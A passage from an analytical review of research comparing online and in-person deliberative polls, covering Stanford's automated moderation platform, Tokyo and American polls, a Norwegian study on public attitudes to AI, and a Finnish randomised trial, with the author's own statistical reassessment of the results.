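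Eight groups are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers admit that they often struggled to tell whether a chat message expressed disagreement. The participants may have found these messages easier to follow, in which case the analysis undercounts disagreement in chat. Min looked informally at the transcripts from the handgun experiment and thought the text groups were the more candid and heated. Moderation may explain why the two studies differ. Min's moderator took the groups through the subject topic by topic, which would have kept a chat on one topic long enough for people to argue.

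### People who choose their own format

All of these studies put people into discussions that researchers had set up. *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* (Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini, 2012) instead used a national telephone survey from early 2003 that asked Americans about discussions they had chosen to join. The sample included 674 people who had attended only in-person meetings about a public issue, 82 who had also taken part online, and just 23 who had taken part only online. "Online" covered both chat rooms and message boards, so it mixed live and delayed discussion.

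In-person meetings appeared more productive. Among people who had only met in person, 53 per cent said the last meeting had ended in a decision, compared with 17 per cent of those who had only taken part online. But the online group had 23 people, four of whom reported a decision, so the true figure for online meetings could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 39 per cent.

The main problem is that people chose where to talk and what to talk about, which a larger sample would not fix. Suppose a parent goes to a meeting about closing the local school and later joins an internet forum on Iraq. The meeting ends in a decision because it was called to make one, while the forum's members have nothing to decide. The parent would report a difference between the formats even if format had no effect. In-person participants in the survey were more likely to have come out of duty or because somebody had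 asked them, which suggests this kind of sorting.

Baek and colleagues can remove stable differences in personality or politics by comparing the answers of the 82 people who had deliberated both online and in person. These people rated the range of views at 6.56 out of 10 online and 4.80 in person, a significant difference. They also reported decisions at 34 per cent of online discussions and 65 per cent of meetings. But a school meeting and an online forum are still different occasions. The survey describes what people found when they went looking for political discussion in 2003, which can't tell us what would happen if an organiser moved a given discussion from a hall to the internet.

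The evidence that online discussion provokes more anger is even weaker. People who had done both rated their anger at 3.93 online and 3.45 in person, but the difference is not statistically significant. Only the comparison with people who never deliberated online is significant, and self-selection affects that comparison most.

### Where the studies agree, and what the technology explains

No organised comparison showed average opinion moving significantly in one direction in person and in the other online. This is weak evidence that the formats have similar effects, because discussion hardly moved the average in Pittsburgh or among Min's students. Of the American experiments, only the foreign-policy polls produced shifts large enough to compare, and the online shifts were about half the size of the in-person ones.

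The studies that kept recruitment and reading material the same found no sign that people learned less online. The one large gap in knowledge appeared where the participants, experts and timetable also differed. Most likely, the channel has little effect on how many facts people learn, provided that they do the reading.

Of the problems with text chat, tangled conversations depended most on the technology. The voice software of 2003 already prevented them by letting only one person speak at a time, and linking each reply to the message it answered would probably remove much of the confusion in text chat. Lower respect between people who type may last longer, since better software still does not let them hear each other. Access and familiarity have also changed. In the survey that Baek and colleagues used, only 4 per cent of Americans had joined an online discussion of a public issue in the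 previous year or so. Davies and Chandler warned in 2011 that findings about online deliberation might change as technologies and their users developed together.

Some of the practical difficulties remained after the move to video. In *Online deliberation is not worse*, an interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, Grönlund describes a citizens' assembly on Zoom in which every group had a moderator, a technical facilitator and a trial run a few days beforehand. Grönlund thought the quality of online discussion "need not be worse" than in person, which is a claim about what good organisers can achieve rather than what usually happens.

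It is less clear whether better technology would have enlarged the small online shifts of 2003. Video would have let the online participants see each other, but they still wouldn't have shared meals, and they would still have been different people from those who went to Philadelphia.

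## The Stanford platform and comparisons between separate events

The voice software of 2003 needed a trained moderator in every group. In 2018, researchers at Stanford began testing a video platform that doesn't need one, so a few people can supervise dozens of discussions at once. In *Online Deliberation Platform*, Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy says the aim is to let an unlimited number of people deliberate in small groups at the same time. The platform hosted its first events with more than 100 participants in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most people from meeting in person. Much of the early evidence that it works as well as in-person deliberation comes from comparing its results with those of face-to-face events held in other years, often on other topics.

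### What happens in a session

Gelauff and colleagues describe sessions that usually last about an hour. Participants open a link, and the software fills one room at a time, with a target of 8 to 15 people each, by drawing at random from those who have arrived. Latecomers miss the main draw and tend to end up together in the last rooms, so the assignment isn't fully random. After some instructions, participants introduce themselves, which also lets them try out the buttons.

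A recorded voice then introduces the first item on the agenda, typically a policy proposal, and the main arguments for and against it appear beside the video. All microphones are off. Anyone who wants to talk clicks "Request to Speak" and gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that everyone can see. Speakers who have more to say go to the back of the queue. Another button lets a participant interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops. People mostly use it to report audio problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

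If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software invites everyone in the room to speak. It also sends a private invitation to anyone who has been silent for longer, usually 180 seconds. It picks the wording at random from up to 20 texts in each language.

Groups decide how long to spend on each item, within limits. Any participant can propose moving on, and the software then polls the room privately. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, vote in favour. Otherwise the software ends the item at 120 per cent of its allotted time, after everyone already in the queue has spoken. The last item ends at 100 per cent, so all rooms finish together.

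In most polls, participants spend the final 15 minutes choosing questions for a panel of experts. Each participant can propose one. The group ranks the proposals, suggests improvements and votes twice to select two.

These rules leave little time for each person. The expert questions take 15 minutes of the hour and the recorded instructions about 5, which leaves at most 40. In a room of 12, that is 3 minutes 20 seconds each, or four full turns and part of a fifth. Someone who joins the queue behind five others may wait almost four minutes to answer a point. The queue makes it easy to get a turn, but it also delays replies, somewhat as a message board does.

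### Which of a moderator's duties the software performs

Keeping time and sharing out turns are easy to automate. The software also follows Stanford's rules about what a moderator must not do, and its polls are anonymous and concern only procedure. It applies these rules the same way in every room, whereas twenty human moderators will differ a little.

Participants and supervisors take over some of the other duties. A participant can report someone for being abusive or going off topic. The rest of the room then votes on whether there was a problem, and a human supervisor sees the result. The software also scores live transcripts for abusive language. A supervisor who sees a serious problem can mute or remove a participant.

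Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* that a human moderator can tell from the conversation and from people's faces when to bring someone in or change the subject, which the software could not do at the time. The software uses a timer instead, so after three minutes it gives the same prompt to someone who is listening closely as to someone who has given up.

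The platform also has no real substitute for a human moderator's duty to keep participants talking to each other, for example by asking one to respond to another's objection. The designers expect people to address each other naturally when there is no moderator to address. That is plausible, but the queue makes it harder, because several people may speak between an objection and the reply.

### Scale, and a year without prompts

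More than 30,000 people had used the platform by December 2025, and Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events with at least 100 participants. The largest, held in 19 languages in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. Other events covered the Chilean constitution, Canadian foreign policy and, more recently, AI.

Most of these events were much shorter than a traditional deliberative poll. In Manchester in 1994, participants spent five and a half hours in their small groups. Only four of the 54 online events scheduled that much small-group time, and 14 scheduled an hour and a half or less. Some events were school or university exercises that did not try to represent a population.

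A list of software changes at the end of the same account reports a serious fault. From February 2025 to February 2026, the speaking prompts did not appear on participants' screens, although the logs recorded them as shown. Up to 13 of the 54 events took place in this period, including one in Nepal that was part of a randomised trial. Quiet participants in these events got no automatic encouragement to speak, so the results come from a platform that lacked one of its main functions.

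The fault also makes the logs misleading. The software normally withholds some prompts at random, which lets researchers test whether seeing a prompt makes people more likely to speak. In the affected year, neither group saw a prompt, so anyone who ran this test on that year's data would probably conclude that prompts don't work.

If discussions had obviously broken down without the prompts, someone would have investigated, and the fault wouldn't have lasted so long. But its duration is only weak evidence that prompts are unnecessary, because the supervisors' logs indicated that everything was normal, and a few more silent participants per room would be easy to miss.

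### A poll in Tokyo and two earlier ones in person

The claim of parity in the 2023 chapter's title rests mainly on one online poll. In 2020, 156 randomly selected residents of Tokyo discussed the future of solar power in 15 groups. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues compared this poll with two in-person polls that had human moderators. In 2012, 285 people came to Tokyo to discuss energy and environmental policy, and in 2014, 204 participants discussed snow removal in Sapporo.

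After each poll, participants rated statements about it from 0 to 10. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the percentage who disagreed (0 to 4) from the percentage who agreed (6 to 10). The scores for seven statements totalled 339 for the online poll, 310 for the 2012 poll and 317 for the 2014 poll. The table gives the scores for six of the statements.

| Statement | In person, 2012 | In person, 2014 | Online, 2020 |
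|---|---|---|---|
| The small groups helped me clarify my position | 84.1 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| Everyone had the opportunity to participate | 77.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| Members participated relatively equally | 44.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| Opposing arguments got a hearing | −14.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| The group covered the important aspects | 52.9 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| I learned a lot about people very different from me | 63.7 | 71.5 | 67.4 |

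The online poll leads only because of the statement about opposing arguments. Without it, the online total would be about 300, between 325 for the 2012 poll and 293 for the 2014 poll. Online participants were asked whether "the discussion platform" had tried to make sure that the group considered opposing arguments, so in-person participants were presumably rating their moderator instead. Helping people clarify their own position is closer to the purpose of deliberation, and the online poll scored lowest on whether the discussion had done this.

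Speaking time was more equal between women and men online. Women spoke for an average of 302 seconds and men for 293, whereas in the 2012 poll women averaged 689 words and men 996. Timed turns and an open queue could easily have this effect, since nobody has to talk over anyone else to be heard. But women were under-represented in the 2012 poll, and the two events were eight years apart. In a similar poll on the platform in Hong Kong, men spoke 14 per cent longer than women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

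The researchers also excluded three of the 15 first-round discussions in Tokyo from their analysis because of technical problems. This is reasonable for studying how people behave when the software works, but an organiser choosing between an online and an in-person event would want to count such failures, because they are one of the main ways an online event can be worse.

The researchers did not compare how far opinions moved or how much people learned. Parity here means that people in different years gave similar ratings to different events. Participants may enjoy a discussion and share the time fairly but still change their minds less than they would have in person. Even the two energy polls took place in different circumstances. The 2012 poll came a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when people had probably already thought a lot about energy and may have arrived with firmer views.

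### America in One Room, in person and online

Two American polls with the same name come closer to allowing a comparison of opinions. The first America in One Room, in 2019, brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the country to discuss five major issues in person. It lasted three days, according to Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that deliberation can bring Democrats and Republicans closer together on the issues that divide them most.

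The second, in the late summer of 2021, used the Stanford platform and dealt only with climate and energy. It had 962 participants in 104 groups, and a control group of 661 people answered the same surveys without deliberating. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Republicans moved furthest, and their support for many proposals rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of building a new generation of nuclear power plants.

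The online event therefore shows that large shifts are possible without a shared room or a human moderator. It also shows that people from opposing parties can move closer together in a discussion run by software, which the theories about missing cues gave some reason to doubt. It is much harder to tell whether the shifts were as large as they would have been in person, because so much else differed between the events.

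| | In person, 2019 | Online, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Five major national issues | Climate and energy |
| Participants | More than 500 registered voters | 962 members of a survey panel |
| Length | Three days | About five hours of small groups in four sessions, plus expert panels |
| Questions in the polarisation score | 26 | 27, chosen by a looser rule |
| Follow-up | About a year later | October 2022, before the midterm elections |

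The two events used different rules for choosing questions, which affects the comparison of polarisation. For the in-person event, a question counted as extremely polarised if at least half of Democrats were on one side and at least half of Republicans on the other, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Only nine of the climate questions met both conditions, so the researchers dropped the first, which gave them 27. Opinions may be easier to shift on the 18 extra questions, because the parties did not start with majorities on opposite sides. The researchers report that the results hold for the nine questions that met both conditions, though with more noise. That supports the finding that the parties moved closer together, but it doesn't make the size of the movement comparable with 2019.

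How long people spent in the online event is also less certain than the schedule suggests. Gelauff and colleagues report from the platform's records that 1,262 people joined at least one room and spent an average of 3.3 hours in discussion. Many who left early would not have completed the final survey, so the 962 people in the analysis probably averaged more.

### Why control groups don't solve the problem

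A control group removes the effect of anything else that changed opinion across the country in the same weeks. It can't correct for some opinions being easier to change than others. In Philadelphia in 2003, the same people in the same rooms changed their views a lot on foreign aid and hardly at all on free trade. Because opinion change can vary this much between topics within one weekend, comparing two events on different topics tells us little about the effect of their formats.

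Suppose an in-person event moves opinion by 0.6 points on one topic, and two years later an online event moves it by 0.6 points on another, each compared with its own control group. Meeting by video may work as well as meeting in person. Or video may have halved the effect, because people would have moved by 1.2 points on the second topic if they had met in person. Both explanations fit the results, and adding participants to either event would not show which is right.

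The year matters for a similar reason. People who have already heard every argument in the news have less to learn from a discussion, so the same event may have a smaller effect at the height of a controversy than before it. The participants differ too, as they did in the 2003 polls. Researchers can weight both samples to match the population on age, sex and education, but not on openness to persuasion, which they haven't measured.

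Repeating the topic and questionnaire would remove part of the problem, but news in the years between the events could still change how people respond.

### What remained a year later

Both American events included a later survey, which is unusual in this field and helps show how long the effects of deliberation last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed the 2019 participants and their control group for about a year. The two groups still differed significantly in their voting intentions and actual votes. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, which they infer from several survey answers because no single question measures it.

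The changes in policy opinions seem to have been less durable. PolicyEd, an educational website, says participants in the 2019 event were more likely to moderate their attitudes in the short run and to engage in civil society in the long run. One of its discussion questions is why people "ultimately went back to their old views". A teaching summary is weaker evidence than the survey data, but the pattern is believable. After a deliberative poll, people return to the same friends, news sources and party leaders as before, and they forget the other side's arguments. An interest in politics may last longer because it leads people to keep following the subject.

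For the online event, the researchers measured how policy opinions shifted between the first two surveys, in August and September 2021. They used the third survey mainly to study voting, so the results don't show whether the Republicans who had come to support climate action still did a year later.

In that third survey, deliberation had no strong overall effect on which party people wanted to control Congress, but it seemed to tie that preference more closely to how important they considered climate. Among people who rated climate as extremely important to their vote, deliberators were about 10 per cent more likely than the control group to want Democratic control. Among those who thought climate unimportant, deliberators were 23 per cent less likely to want it. In the control group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. The survey found no such contrast for crime or democracy,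 which the participants had not discussed.

The researchers take this as a sign that deliberation makes people vote more on the issues. However, they measured how important people thought climate was only after the event, and the discussions may have changed those ratings. If the discussions persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion that climate matters, the deliberators who still thought it unimportant would be the most committed sceptics, who would be less likely to support Democrats whether or not they had deliberated. The analysis adjusts for party and earlier opinions on climate, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

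There is somewhat better evidence that people's general outlook on climate changed for longer. The researchers tested whether greater worry, changed beliefs and more knowledge explained why deliberators gave climate more weight when voting. They tested each explanation twice, using changes up to September 2021 and then changes up to October 2022. Five of the six tests were significant, so at least two of the three changes must have been detectable a year later. The tests assume that nothing else affected both people's outlook and their priorities as voters. A participant who joined an environmental group in 2022 for unrelated reasons would violate that assumption.

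None of this shows whether the effects of online deliberation last as long as those of meeting in person. One follow-up concerned a presidential election and the other a midterm, and they measured different things. A fair test would require asking participants in both formats the same policy questions, immediately after deliberation and again a year later.

### Two topics as each other's control in Norway

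Another weakness of the control group in the 2021 poll was that its members only had to fill in surveys, whereas the participants had agreed to spend hours talking to strangers about climate policy. People willing to do that may also follow the news more closely and change their opinions more between surveys, even without any discussion.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, reduced this problem by giving both groups something to discuss. In 2022, they recruited 207 Norwegians for online deliberation on the Stanford platform. Of these, 118 discussed whether public authorities should use AI in three kinds of decision, and the other 89 discussed carbon capture. Both groups answered the questions about AI before and after their discussions. Since both groups had volunteered for an online discussion and taken part in one, a difference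 between them is more likely to come from the subject they discussed.

Participants rated their support for each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. These are the averages Arnesen and colleagues report, with the effect calculated as the change in the AI group minus the change in the other group.

| Use of AI | AI group, before | AI group, after | Other group, before | Other group, after | Effect |
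|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.9 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 1.0 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.8 |

These effects are large. On parole, the AI group went from leaning against to leaning in favour, while the other group hardly changed. All three are statistically significant. The test treats members of a discussion group as independent, but even the smallest effect would stay significant if we applied the design effect of 1.45 from the earlier example.

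Participants in the AI group also rated their own knowledge of AI 0.39 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 points in the other group. These self-ratings are weaker evidence of learning than a factual test would be, because people can feel better informed after a discussion without having learned much.

The experience of using the platform probably explains very little of the shift in support for AI, because the carbon capture group used the same software and its support for AI barely moved. Without that group, it would be harder to tell whether a pleasant conversation run by software had made people warm to automated decisions in general, whatever arguments they had heard.

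The sample was less representative than its random selection suggests. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the Norwegian population, and fewer than one in a hundred took part. Of the participants, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of non-participants. People over 70 were also under-represented. Weighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but those weights do not correct for education or interest in the subject.

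The Norwegian study has a more basic limitation as evidence about format. Both groups met on the same platform, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any effect the platform has regardless of topic. If video reduced the effect of every discussion by a third, the data would not show it. The study could have detected such a reduction if another group, randomly chosen from the same volunteers, had discussed AI in person. In 2023, researchers in Finland ran a trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person, on an ordinary video call or on the Stanford platform.

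## The Finnish trial of three formats

In November 2023, 671 Finns each spent a weekend discussing drug policy and fuel taxes in a deliberative poll called the Citizens' Parliament. The organisers drew lots to decide who would meet in a Helsinki hotel, who would talk on Zoom with a human moderator and who would use the automated Stanford platform. All three formats had the same topics, briefing material and experts, so the trial avoids most of the problems of comparing separate events. The hotel and Zoom groups differed in place, while the Zoom and platform groups differed in moderator, so the trial also separates the effects of the two.

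### Recruitment and procedure

The organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, according to their final report, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024). Almost 8 per cent volunteered, a much better response than in the Norwegian study. The researchers then picked participants at random within quotas for sex, age, education, language and electoral district. The participants resembled the population fairly well, although 39 per cent were under 35, compared with 24 per cent of Finns. Each participant received 200 euros.

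The topics were four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that can go to the Finnish parliament once 50,000 people have signed them. One would have set up a trial of supervised rooms for drug use, and another would have legalised cannabis. A third would have adjusted the fuel tax to keep fuel prices down, and the fourth would have abolished a special tax on diesel vehicles.

Participants received a briefing booklet a week in advance. During the weekend they watched a video summary, talked in random groups of about ten, and questioned nine experts in three hearings. The same trained moderators worked on Zoom and in the hotel, so better moderation is unlikely to explain a difference between those two formats. Online participants appeared on video under their own names, so anonymity cannot explain any of the results that follow.

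The in-person format had 200 participants, Zoom 234 and the platform 237. In *Kansalaisparlamentti*, a presentation given six months earlier, Grönlund (2023) already planned for about 200 people in person and 400 online, so the unequal numbers are not a sign that people avoided the hotel. Jäske (2024), a member of the research team, reported few absences overall when she presented preliminary results the following January.

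However, the researchers have not published how many people dropped out of each format after the draw. A weekend in Helsinki is a bigger commitment for someone from Lapland than joining a call, even with travel, hotel and meals paid for. If rural drivers dropped out of the in-person format more often, the remaining participants would already have been less supportive of low fuel prices before deliberating. The in-person participants did begin with the lowest support for keeping fuel prices down, at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.5 on the platform, though chance could produce a gap of that size.

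### A control group with no published results

It is unclear whether anyone answered the surveys without deliberating. *Annual report 2023* (2024), from Samforsk, the research institute that ran the project, mentions "three treatment conditions, and a control group", but the final report and the team's conference abstracts describe only the three formats. Either a control group existed and nobody has published its answers, or the annual report is wrong.

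Comparing the formats doesn't require a control group, but without one, some of the change in opinion on fuel taxes could be due to a change in the price of petrol. Participants filled in three questionnaires before they met, which could show how much their answers drifted over that period, but the published results give only a single "before" average for each question.

### How far opinions moved

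Participants rated their agreement with each initiative from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The averages for each format come from Jäske's preliminary slides. When combined across formats, they match the final report's averages for all four initiatives, so later corrections to the data probably changed little.

| Initiative | Automated platform | Zoom | In person |
|---|---|---|---|
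| Allow a trial of drug-use rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 to 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 to 6.7 (+1.0) |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 to 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 to 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 to 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 to 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 to 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Abolish the diesel vehicle tax | 6.2 to 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 to 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 to 4.2 (−1.8) |

Average opinion moved in the same direction in every format, and it moved furthest in person on all four initiatives. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.5 points in person, 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 on the platform. The gap is similar to the one in the 2003 foreign-policy polls, but in this trial participants were assigned to formats at random.

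The formats also led to different conclusions on fuel. After deliberating, people on the platform still clearly supported the fuel-price initiative, while people who met in person were close to neutral. On the diesel tax, the platform groups ended slightly in favour of abolition, the Zoom groups exactly in the middle and the in-person groups against.

The organisers sent parliament's finance committee a statement on the fuel initiatives. In their final report, Grönlund and colleagues conclude from the combined results that a majority still supported the fuel-price initiative after deliberation and that the diesel initiative had lost its majority. The combined averages, 6.1 for the fuel-price initiative and 4.9 for the diesel initiative, depend on how many people used each format. Support for the fuel-price initiative might have averaged about 5.2 if everyone had met in the hotel, and the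 diesel initiative might have stayed above the midpoint if everyone had used the platform.

### Could the fuel-price gap be chance?

Support for the fuel-price initiative fell by 0.4 points on the platform and by 1.8 in person, a gap of 1.4. The researchers have not published significance tests or standard deviations for the separate formats, but a rough check is possible with two assumptions. One is that individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the other is a design effect of 1.45. Both values come from the invented example at the start, not from Finnish data. The standard error of the gap is then

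2.5 × √(1.45 × (1/237 + 1/200)) = 0.29

The gap is almost five standard errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. Rounding in the published averages could change the gap by at most 0.2.

Less favourable assumptions weaken the result. With a standard deviation of 3.5 and a within-group correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.56 and the gap is 2.5 standard errors. That would still be significant for a single planned comparison. But this is the largest of twelve possible gaps between pairs of formats, and it would no longer be significant after correcting for its selection from those twelve.

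Differences between the participants do not convincingly explain the gap either. The platform groups began with higher support, so they had more room to fall. Adjusting the final opinions for the starting ones would widen the gap to between 1.4 and 1.9 points. Education mattered a lot on this question. Across all formats, support fell by 1.6 points among people with higher education and by 0.6 among those with only basic schooling. But even if everyone in the hotel had been a graduate and nobody on the platform had gone beyond basic schooling, that difference would produce a gap of only one point.

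Under the original assumptions, the 1.1-point gap on the diesel tax is nearly four standard errors, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance. Chance would often produce gaps as large as those on the two drug initiatives, which were 0.3 and 0.2 points.

### Separating the room from the moderator

The Zoom groups moved less than the in-person groups on all four questions, by 0.5 points on drug-use rooms, 0.5 on cannabis, 0.4 on fuel prices and 0.6 on the diesel tax. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.29, so none is convincing by itself. Their consistency is more persuasive, but the same people answered all four questions, so these are not four independent tests. The average difference is 0.5 points. Its standard error is about 0.15 if a person's changes on the four questions are unrelated and 0.29 if they always move together, so the average difference is between 1.7 and 3.4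 standard errors.

Meeting on Zoom therefore probably reduced the shift by about a third. Participants in both formats could see and hear each other and had the same moderators, so the most obvious explanation is the informal contact that in-person participants had over meals and in the hotel, though the trial didn't test this directly. Grönlund and colleagues also don't say whether each format met on both weekends. If the in-person groups had a weekend to themselves, news from the week between may explain part of the difference.

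The effect of replacing the human moderator varied more by topic. On the drug initiatives, the platform groups moved slightly more than the Zoom groups, by 0.2 and 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. On fuel prices they moved one point less, about 3.6 standard errors, and on the diesel tax half a point less. Most of the fuel-price gap between the platform and the hotel was therefore a gap between the platform and Zoom groups, who all took part from home. That difference had to do with the platform, which replaces the moderator but also limits speaking turns and makes people queue for them.

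### Why the fuel taxes may have diverged more

Jäske reported that participants found the drug questions easier to discuss than fuel taxation, which was difficult because it was technical. The knowledge test supports this. The average share of correct answers rose from 33 to 65 per cent on the four drug questions and from 28 to 46 per cent on the four fuel questions. Even after the weekend, only a third of participants could pick out the components of the fuel tax. A quarter chose the correct meaning of "effort-sharing sector" in climate policy, the share expected from guessing among the four options.

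The differences by education suggest the same thing. Graduates changed their minds much more than people with basic schooling on both fuel initiatives, but less on drug-use rooms (0.5 points compared with 1.0). People can discuss drug-use rooms by drawing on their values or on someone they know. Arguments about who pays a fuel tax and how cutting it would affect emissions are harder to follow without some practice or help.

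A human moderator can't supply the missing facts but can ask someone to explain what they meant. Turns on the platform last 45 seconds, which is enough to say that addicts deserve help but hardly enough to explain how diesel and petrol are taxed differently. Some groups may also have found the tax discussion tedious and voted to cut it short. Researchers could easily check this by looking for such votes in the platform's logs and comparing the time groups spent on each topic.

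One result doesn't fit this explanation well. The platform fell further behind Zoom on fuel prices than on diesel, even though the diesel initiative was more technical. The wording may be responsible. The fuel-price statement was about securing reasonable fuel prices, and with them everyone's freedom to travel in the way that suits them best. It didn't mention tax. Most people would agree with it on first reading and change their answer only after connecting cheap fuel with lost revenue or higher emissions, so a thin discussion would leave their answer unchanged.

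Grönlund and colleagues have a better measure than the single fuel-price statement, an index of ten statements about fuel taxation scored from 1 to 4. Among all participants, the index fell from 3.39 to 3.21, or 6 per cent of its scale, while the score on the single statement fell by 12 per cent of its scale. The single statement may therefore exaggerate how far people's views on fuel taxation changed. Publishing the index separately for each format would show whether the statement also exaggerates the gap between formats.

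The trial also had only one technical theme, fuel taxes, which differ from drug policy in other ways. Most obviously, nearly every driver who came to support the taxes would be agreeing to pay more. People may need more persuasion to accept a cost to themselves than to tolerate something that other people do, and a room full of strangers explaining their reasons may persuade them more than a series of short speeches. A trial would need several technical topics, including some that cost participants nothing, to separate the effect of a topic being technical from the effect of its personal cost.

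### What participants learned and how they felt about it

Knowledge rose in all three formats, with the largest gain on Zoom. The knowledge figures come from Jäske, and the satisfaction figures from Grönlund and colleagues.

| Outcome | Automated platform | Zoom | In person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factual questions answered correctly, before | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Share answered correctly, after | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
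| Very or fairly satisfied with the event | 83% | 93% | 95% |
| Very satisfied | 39% | 46% | 70% |

Participants gained 1.6 correct answers out of eight on the platform, 2.1 on Zoom and 1.9 in person. Meeting in the same room therefore brought no visible advantage in learning. The platform may have been slightly worse. If we also assume that individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference of 0.06 (half a question) between the platform and Zoom is about two standard errors, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

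Much of the learning probably came from the booklet, which everyone received. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 29 percentage points on the six questions the booklet answered, compared with 13 on the two it did not. This agrees with the evidence from Pittsburgh, where discussion added little to what people learned by reading. So the test may have had little chance of detecting how the format affects learning through discussion.

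The final report overstates the result in one place. Grönlund and colleagues write that more than 55 per cent of participants answered every question correctly after the event, which is impossible because only 25 per cent answered the hardest question correctly. The 55 per cent figure is the average share of correct answers.

Differences in learning don't explain why opinions moved further in person, because the Zoom groups learned at least as much. They might help explain why opinions on fuel shifted only slightly on the platform, if participants there learned less about fuel taxes, but the published figures don't break knowledge down by both topic and format.

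The formats differed most clearly in how satisfied participants were, and the researchers do report a statistically significant difference here. On Zoom, 93 per cent were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 95 per cent at the hotel, but the share who were very satisfied was 24 percentage points higher at the hotel. Some of that enthusiasm may have been for a free weekend away with meals, so it is weak evidence about the discussions themselves.

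Ratings of the small groups are more informative. According to Jäske, participants on the platform were the least likely to feel they had played an important role, dared to say what they really thought, or been heard. They also gave the lowest marks for how well others justified their opinions. The differences between Zoom and the hotel were smaller. Gelauff and colleagues designed the platform so that groups would take ownership of the conversation instead of relying on a moderator, but the Finnish participants seem to have felt less ownership without one.

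Participants also rated the automated moderator as the least even-handed, which is surprising because the software gives everyone the same amount of time. Perhaps people judge fairness by whether somebody notices that they have been silent or interrupted, rather than by equal time. The fault that later hid the platform's speaking prompts began in 2025, so it can't explain these ratings.

The ratings were still high. Across all formats, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for being listened to and 8.0 for others giving reasons for their opinions. But the automated discussions, which had no human moderator, were rated lower than the alternatives, even though participants were assigned to formats by lottery and discussed the same topics. This counts against the Tokyo poll's claim of parity.

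### The researchers' conclusion

Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues hypothesised in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an abstract written before the analysis was complete, that changes in opinion and knowledge would not differ between the formats. Grönlund and Herne report slight differences in the degree of change in a later abstract, *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, but conclude that the format did not affect the outcomes overall. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues also describe the changes in opinion as similar in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, before turning to political trust and people's confidence that they can take part in politics.

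There is a reasonable case for this reading. All three formats moved average opinion the same way on every initiative, and in all of them knowledge rose and opinions became less polarised. An organiser who only wanted to know which way informed opinion moves would have got the same answer from any of them. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, also quotes Herne as saying that automated discussions are considerably cheaper and therefore a viable way to involve more people.

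But "slight" is hard to reconcile with a shift more than four times as large in one format as in another. Jäske was more cautious in the slides, noting that opinion change appeared to be largest in person but that the analysis was unfinished. Jäske also listed the platform groups as an exception to the fall in support for the fuel-price initiative. That fall of 0.4 points is about two standard errors from zero under the assumptions used above, so it is uncertain even whether support moved in the same direction in every format.

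Claiming that the format made no difference also requires an equivalence test. A reasonable margin is half the in-person shift on each initiative, as suggested earlier for the invented trial. With the same assumed standard deviation and design effect, only two of the eight comparisons with the in-person groups would pass: the platform on cannabis and Zoom on fuel prices. Both pass so narrowly that rounding in the averages could reverse the result. For most of the others, the data can't rule out that moving online removed more than half of the effect. On fuel prices, the platform's observed shortfall is already larger than the margin.

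People in the hotel may have changed their opinions more because they wanted to agree with each other, so their larger shift isn't necessarily a better one. Participants reported little pressure to agree, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but people are often unaware of such pressure. The trial can show that the formats led to different opinions on fuel taxes, but not which opinion was more considered.

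More than two years after the event, no journal article with significance tests for the separate formats appears to have been published. The work was still being presented in a seminar talk, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* (2025), in Barcelona that December. The individual answers would replace both assumptions in the calculation above with measured values, and a short analysis would then show whether the gap on fuel prices is as reliable as it looks.

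## Randomised trials in Nepal, Britain and the United States

Three more trials randomly assigned people to deliberate online or in person, one in the United States in 2012 and the others in Nepal and Britain in 2025. None shows a large disadvantage for meeting online. But the trials differ in how much else varied between the online and in-person groups, and each could have missed a difference big enough to matter to an organiser.

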